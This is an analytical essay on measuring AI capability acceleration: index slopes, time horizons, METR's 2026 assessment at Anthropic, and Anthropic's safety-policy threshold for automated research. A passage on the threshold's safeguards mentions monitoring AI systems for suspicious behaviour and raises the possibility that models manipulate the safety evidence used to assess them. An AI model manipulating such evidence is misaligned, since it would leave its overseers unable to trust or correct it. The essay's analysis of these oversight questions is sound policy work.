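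The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores mean anything. It also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scored 126 in the edition with scores up to August 2026, but 122 in the November edition, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

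Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with both internal and public tests, which lets it include unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists several weaknesses. Most of the tests were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, other reasonable choices of tests would have changed its score, and few tests and models link the internal results to the public ones.

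### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours instead of points. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

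Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The predicted success rate therefore falls by only 30 percentage points when tasks become 14 times as long, and such a flat curve makes the 50% crossing point hard to locate. If the model succeeded 5 percentage points more often on tasks of about 14 hours, its 50% horizon would rise to about 20 hours.

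The uncertainty in time horizons carries over to doubling times. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, from an older set of tasks, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 118 days. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1.8 to 20 hours, and the doubling time would be 191 days at the bottom and 76 days at the top. The doubling time also depends on the starting point, and is 171 days when measured from GPT-4 in March 2023. For METR's newer set of tasks, Globaia gives 129 days since 2023.

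The newer set has 31 tasks that would take a person at least 8 hours, and the longest takes about 30. Once a model completes most of these, its horizon depends on a few failures and on how far METR extends the curve beyond its tasks. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable. It told Anthropic only that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. A much better model might get the same result, so the 50% horizon can't show whether progress has sped up since spring 2026. Todd recommends watching the 80% horizon, which he expected to be about 6 hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of the tasks.

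### Dividing one slope by another

To calculate an acceleration, an analyst lists the models that set a record when they came out and chooses a break date. The analyst then fits a straight line to the scores on each side of that date and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set records. It tried 5,000 break dates and chose 8 April 2024, where two connected lines fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% speed-up in its headline.

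When Epoch also repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 (90% interval) and the break date from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the statistical criterion. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence of how much or exactly when. Only 6 of the 17 records came before the break, and the score for one of them, GPT-4, could plausibly be anything from 115 to 133.

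An official in late 2026 would want to know whether the pace has risen again since then. The table shows the results of applying the same method to the record-setting models in Epoch AI's later edition, using separate lines instead of connected ones.

| Earlier line starts with | Break | Later line ends with | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | October 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 1.5 |
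| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | October 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 1.04 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | October 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 1.3 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | January 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 1.4 |

The first three rows use the same break and the same later models, yet the acceleration is 50% in one and almost nothing in another. The difference comes from late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The record jumped by nearly 13 points in six months. A line that starts in April 2024 includes the whole jump, which makes it so steep that the later period hardly looks faster. Reports of an acceleration therefore have to state when the earlier period begins as well as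 when it ends.

A single new model can also change the result. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by about 15 points a year. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, which raises the average since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year. Nobody can yet tell whether that jump starts a steeper trend.

Public scores also depend on how long developers wait before releasing models. Suppose a company improves its models by a steady 15 points a year and, over one year, cuts the delay before release from six months to two. The public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve, so public scores rise by 20 points that year although research is no faster. Including unreleased models avoids this problem, but only the company has their scores. METR included unreleased models when it calculated a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, and Globaia reports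 that the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are added.

### Lines, jumps and curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend on four measures of capability, fitting each shape to early data and checking how well it predicted the results of later models. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. On all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

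Several smooth curves fit the data nearly as well as two straight lines, including some that keep getting steeper. Two straight lines would mean that the pace rose once and then held steady, while a steepening curve would mean that it will keep increasing. Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

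Test-makers may have added to the effect. They try to design tests that distinguish between the newest models, and reasoning models made harder mathematics and programming problems necessary for this. If such tests fill the upper part of the index, high scores depend on what reasoning models do best. Agreement between the index and the time horizon is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely heavily on the same kinds of task.

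### Did Claude Mythos Preview mark a new break?

Todd uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company made about six months' progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That is three times the old rate. The ratio is smaller when measured from Opus 4.5, one model earlier. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, Anthropic made nine months' progress in the five months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or 1.8 times the old rate.

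Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview, but outsiders converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale and estimated that it would get about 161, which was roughly on trend. The two findings are therefore not independent measurements, and they differ partly because they compare Mythos Preview with different models. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on Epoch's index, so 161 was a large step for Anthropic. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 later in April, so Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI.

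The conversion was also unreliable because Anthropic had mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the June version. The two versions are 4.3 points apart on Epoch's scale, more than three months of progress at the recent pace. Todd believes the conversion corrected for only part of this difference, so the converted score was slightly too high.

The choice of tests could also explain some of the disagreement. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to long programming tasks, and Epoch's to difficult mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index is the better guide to whether models can speed up research, even though outsiders can't check it. But one model is too little evidence for a new trend on either index. On Epoch's index, the highest public score rose by less than one point between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and the start of August.

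### Gain per cycle

A slope doesn't show whether a faster pace comes from bigger improvements or more frequent ones. The *gain per cycle* is how many points higher a model scores than the model that helped build it. Dividing this gain by the length of the cycle gives the pace. Nobody outside a company can see when a cycle begins or ends, but release dates give a rough idea. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's Opus models.

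| Model | Points gained | Days since previous Opus model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 1.4 | 75 | 7 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.5 | 111 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.0 | 73 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 1.0 | 70 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 1.8 | 42 | 16 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.9 | 57 | 25 |

The first three models each took 86 days and gained 4.0 points on average, while the last three took 56 days and gained 2.2. Anthropic was releasing models more often, but each one improved by less, and the overall pace fell slightly, from 17 points a year to 14. Someone who looked only at the release dates or only at the gains would have misjudged the pace, seeing either an acceleration or a sharper slowdown.

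Even this reading is uncertain, because each score could be off by about 2 points either way, so Opus 4.7 may not have been better than Opus 4.6. Each model also may not have been the main one used to help build the next. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview by April and may have relied on it more than on Opus 4.7 when they built the later models.

A larger gain isn't evidence of self-improvement if the company also used more chips and staff. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore counts a "positive recursive gain" only when a model that its predecessor helped to create makes a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same inputs. It reserves the term "recursive improvement" for such gains over successive generations, measured with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work. The Opus table can't meet that standard because Anthropic's inputs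 did not stay fixed.

### From one cycle to the next

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* breaks the loop down into four quantities that a company might measure. The *strength of feedback*, *a*, is how much more productive research could become for each unit of extra capability. The *share carried through*, χ, is how much of that potential survives review, testing and training to reach the next model. The *rising difficulty*, σ, is how much harder each unit of progress makes the next. The fourth is the delay, τ, before an improvement comes back as faster research. The first three combine into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

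$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. Below 1, its effect fades.

Suppose that each index point could make research 8% more productive, that half of that gain reaches the next model, and that each point makes the next one 5% harder to achieve. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 8 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the company speeds up its reviews so that three-quarters of the gain reaches the next model, the number rises to 1.2. The loop now amplifies itself instead of fading, but the model is no more capable than before, so a test of the model alone would miss the change.

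For quite a while, a capability index would look much the same whether or not a company's progress was self-amplifying. Suppose a lucky discovery puts the company one point ahead of where it would have been, while it progresses at 15 points a year with a delay of half a year. According to Burtsev's equations, the lead after a year is about 1.11 points if the reproduction number is 1.2 and about 0.89 if it is 0.8. The difference is a small fraction of the error in any index score. Burtsev therefore treats rapid progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

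The delay limits how quickly such a loop can accelerate. Adding chips and researchers can make the lead grow by a factor of at most 1.2 every half-year, or 1.44 a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

A number below 1 can still be cause for concern. In one of Burtsev's simulations it never reaches 1, yet the feedback brings forward a model with broad, roughly human-level abilities by 2.7 years out of 24. The number could also be below 1 at every company but above 1 for the industry, if companies learn enough from one another's advances. These illustrations use assumed inputs, because existing evidence isn't enough to estimate *a*, χ and σ separately. The delay is probably the easiest of the four to measure, because companies know when they started using each model.

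### A scale with no natural unit

All of these calculations assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Physics gives us a reason to treat the step from 10 to 20 degrees as equal to the step from 20 to 30, but nothing comparable exists for AI capability. Here are four imaginary models on three scales, assuming that the time horizon doubles every 5 index points and that the test has a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.2.

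| Model | Index | Time horizon | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 | 1 hour | 50% |
| Second | 150 | 4 hours | 88% |
| Third | 160 | 16 hours | 98% |
| Fourth | 170 | 64 hours | 99.8% |

If the models arrive a year apart, progress is steady on the index, speeds up when measured in hours and has nearly stopped on the test, even though all three columns rank the models in the same order and describe the same abilities. The same thing happens with real data. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, the time horizon grew by 114 minutes in all the years up to Claude Opus 4.1 and by another 175 minutes with Opus 4.5, but few people would say that one model made more progress than all earlier research combined.

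Analysts usually plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. This is a reasonable choice, but other scales are possible. The index's formula also depends on a choice, since a different curve relating capability to test scores would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A rule that takes effect when progress reaches twice its earlier pace must therefore specify the scale used to measure progress.

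One solution is to convert points into a quantity that has a unit, such as training compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute each year. This conversion relies on the assumption that a doubling always adds the same number of points. Burtsev instead defines capability by how much cheaper it becomes to complete a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard, at constant prices. A 50% saving then means the same thing in any year, although someone still has to choose the tasks and keep them difficult enough.

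### What would have happened without AI

An accurate measurement of an acceleration doesn't show what caused it. To find how much of it is due to AI, an analyst has to estimate how fast the developer would have progressed with the same growth in computing power, data and staff but no help from AI.

Suppose a developer's pace rises from 15 to 24 points a year, while its training compute goes from doubling twice a year to doubling three times. At 4.5 points per doubling, the extra compute accounts for 4.5 of the 9 additional points. If better data and more staff account for another 1.5, the remaining 3 points, a third of the acceleration, could be due to AI. But if a doubling of compute is worth only 3 points, the remainder is 4.5 points, or half. The remainder also includes luck, measurement errors and good ideas that people had without AI.

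The speed-up in 2024 shows why AI should not be assumed to be the cause of faster progress. Epoch AI links it to several changes that came at about the same time: developers trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, had them write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power for each answer. Anthropic's coding agent cannot have contributed because it launched in February 2025.

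Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's jump are a fluke or an unusually large training run. The model cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic also used five times the compute to train it, that alone would add about 10 points at the rate above, more than the 7 or 8 points expected from six months of normal progress. But price is a crude guide to training compute, and the trend already included some growth in compute. Todd doubts that help from earlier models caused the jump, because Greenblatt estimates that even Mythos Preview gives a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, far short of three. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers.

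An experiment would give a more direct answer than another trend line. A company could give each of two successive models the same system to improve, with equal chips, time and human help. If the newer model achieved more, the company could repeat the test with the next pair to see whether the advantage was growing. A third group, in which researchers worked without AI, would help show how much of the improvement was due to AI, though METR's second trial suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.

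## An outside inspection: METR at Anthropic, 2026

Outsiders trying to judge whether a developer's research has sped up usually can't see its unreleased models, its training compute or the growth of its research teams. Anthropic showed METR all three. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff went through the company's internal records and interviewed its researchers. In an assessment published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers can check part of the evidence for the speedup, but very little of the evidence that AI was the main reason for it.

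### What METR saw

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude models, mostly to analyse data. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR had asked for.

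*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't offered the chance. It relied on scores Anthropic had measured. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the best informed on the subject, spent a lot of time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. Their help probably saved METR from misreading the records, but it also means METR could easily have missed a mistake in the records themselves.

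The company's incentives are unclear. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also lead officials to impose stricter rules.

METR's staff had reasons to expect a smaller effect, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening. Research gets harder as it advances, and progress depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the internal evidence, most people on the project came to believe in the doubling, though some disagreement remained. Their change of mind is a modest reason to think the unpublished evidence is persuasive.

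### Two years of progress in one

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

The measurement includes models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day when most employees got access to them.

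These models help settle whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. If a company usually gains 15 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 10, the company gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times its usual pace, and then goes back to 15. Only later models can show whether the faster pace has lasted, and Anthropic's newest ones were all internal. thezvi reports that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier Haiku model. As a result, METR considers a lasting change more plausible.

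A jump could still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a lasting acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier slope, rather than 1.9 times. This is a reader's rough exercise with few data points, but it shows that the estimate depends on whether one assumes a jump.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. Overall, METR judges the ratio to be about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgement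 also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The timing also differs, since the ratio of 1.9 describes a whole year and METR's judgement is about the pace in October 2026. If the pace had risen evenly through the year and averaged 1.9 times its old level, it would have reached 2.8 times that level by the end. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

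### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

METR compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in that period, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

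nostalgebraist makes a more specific objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The acceleration in public scores in 2024 came with reasoning models and was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate similarly until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from large-scale reasoning training.

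This objection weakens METR's explanation more than its measurement. If it is right, Anthropic's models would still be improving about twice as fast as before, but AI assistance might not be the cause. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, although coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. A better training method can therefore keep progress fast for some time without AI doing much of the research.

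METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI's contribution has grown since then, so AI may now be sustaining an acceleration that began for other reasons. This is how Cotra (2026) describes the finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, and she notes that METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted.

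Evidence from OpenAI could help decide between the explanations. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a second acceleration at OpenAI. nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration there. But public scores leave out OpenAI's unreleased models, so a similar study of OpenAI would be a better test.

### What "80% due to AI" means

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may well have kept adding chips, but growth at the old rate would only have supported the old pace of progress. The finding counts against Benjamin Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training run caused Mythos Preview's jump, at least as an explanation for the whole year's acceleration. Better data, more computing power for experiments or a larger staff could still have caused it. One researcher told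 METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The meaning of the percentage also depends on how the causes combine.

If the effects of the causes add, doubling the pace means gaining 100% of the old pace. AI contributes 80 percentage points of that gain, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the effects multiply, AI's factor is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes the remaining factor of about 1.15. The table applies both methods to METR's central estimate and to the two values that would not have surprised it.

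| Overall acceleration | From AI alone, if causes add | From AI alone, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty about the inputs. METR's firmer claim is only that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the overall acceleration was a factor of 2 and AI's share was 55%, both methods give a factor of about 1.5 for AI alone.

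### From a faster company back to faster researchers

The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher recalled that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI, they now test far more ideas. Staff mainly described AI as an assistant to human researchers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

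In the staff polls, where people voted by adding emoji to a Slack message, staff reported an average twelvefold gain from the most capable internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight, but Cotra argues, working backwards from the doubling, that the answers may be about right.

She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, which gives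 an uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more to keep up the new pace. Before this adjustment, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 6.25. If the same effort achieves a fifth less, the required uplift rises to about 10. Cotra's own guess is also about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

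The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of a doubling, so it can't also be evidence that it did. The result also depends on the formula. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which has no separate step for ideas getting harder to find, an uplift of only about 4 is enough to make progress 1.8 times as fast. But both calculations support Cotra's more general point that if AI caused most of the doubling, researchers must have sped up much more than the company did.

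### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a computer program or a language model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much.

Naam raises the same concern about AI benchmarks, arguing that mechanically marked tests tend to use tidy problems, even within computer science. He compares forecasts based on such tests with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it can't show that METR's estimate is too high.

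METR lists the index's focus on easily checked tasks as a limitation. It also lists the opposite concern, that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A stronger test would give Anthropic's successive models the same open-ended research projects and have outside experts judge the results. METR's interviews and internal documents may contain some evidence of this kind, but a reader can't tell how much that evidence contributed to the final judgement.

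### Whether the pace could rise further

METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic improvement, data, training compute and computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

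Those four limits don't include the time people need to check AI's work, which Anthropic expects to become a bottleneck. Progress can also continue without speeding up further. METR therefore concludes only that, because it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, there is a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress even more.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, the published slopes are too uncertain to show whether it is compounding.

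### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Clearly describing some redactions would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

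METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might therefore reach a different conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing.

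His argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method. But it also leaves the public least able to check the most important part of METR's explanation, the cause of the speed-up, which anyone testing the 80% figure needs to know. The argument is much weaker for summary figures, as Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better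 than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Knowing that Anthropic's estimate was close to 2 and might be too low would hardly have helped a competitor build a better model, but it would have been very useful to an official deciding whether to act.

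thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Readers could compare that analysis with METR's if the company gave its central estimate, the range around it and the period it used as a baseline, none of which would reveal how it trains its models.

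## Company thresholds, laws and bills

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written thresholds for automated research, but the companies' thresholds measure different things. Lawmakers have mostly left the measuring to the companies. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover developers' use of AI in their own research or don't name any indicators to report.

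### How Anthropic defines a doubling

The threshold appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also meet it if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that was probably related to automated research.

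The dispute is about dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as extra staff or computing power. Third, it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

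Anthropic defines a doubling as making two years' progress in one. In its example, a developer normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency every year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the developer has doubled its pace only when it gains about 81-fold in one year. The table shows how much faster software would have to improve if compute kept tripling.

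| Yearly gain in software | Yearly gain in compute | Combined gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

Software progress has to triple its pace, because compute growth contributes no more than before, and researchers' productivity would have to rise even more. Anthropic warns in a footnote against confusing a doubling of the pace of capabilities progress with a doubling of researchers' productivity, which its own earlier wording had allowed. In February 2026 the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes that the April version refers to capabilities.

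The current version no longer names a period. With a fixed period, outsiders can calculate the rate for that period once and keep using it. Only Anthropic has the data to estimate the rate it would expect today without AI's help, and that estimate can change every year.

### What Anthropic has said it will do

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 it had launched these projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It plans to test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the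 participants in its public bug bounty programme combined.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that no malicious insider, even one with the highest level of access, could cause one by misusing them. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI might be producing much of the evidence for these arguments, so analysts would have to consider whether the models had manipulated it. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to following these recommendations.

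Anthropic's commitment to pause is now conditional too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now promises to delay if it has or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI releases models with similar scores. If both conditions held, Anthropic would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

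Anthropic has made a firmer commitment to obtain a full external review whenever one of its risk reports covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think the redactions were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, which METR could not do in its voluntary assessment.

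### From "less than 2" to "met"

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In September, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model) that it had found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The next changes came in documents for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI system, compares the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

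After METR published its findings on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra compared them with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

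Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the investor document is about the company's research as a whole. In the same document, Anthropic removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Rodriguez also reports, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that the company has not said what it will do next, only that it is evaluating the implications.

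It is therefore unclear which commitments now apply. Anthropic's planned measures are tied to the threshold itself, but the company must obtain an external review only once it concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. It could say that it has reached the threshold without having a model that requires the review. The promise to delay also covers models that the company "will imminently" develop, so a forecast could satisfy the promise's first condition. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the one after August's is due between November and February. In that report, Anthropic will have to discuss whether it has crossed the threshold.

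### The words that decide the answer

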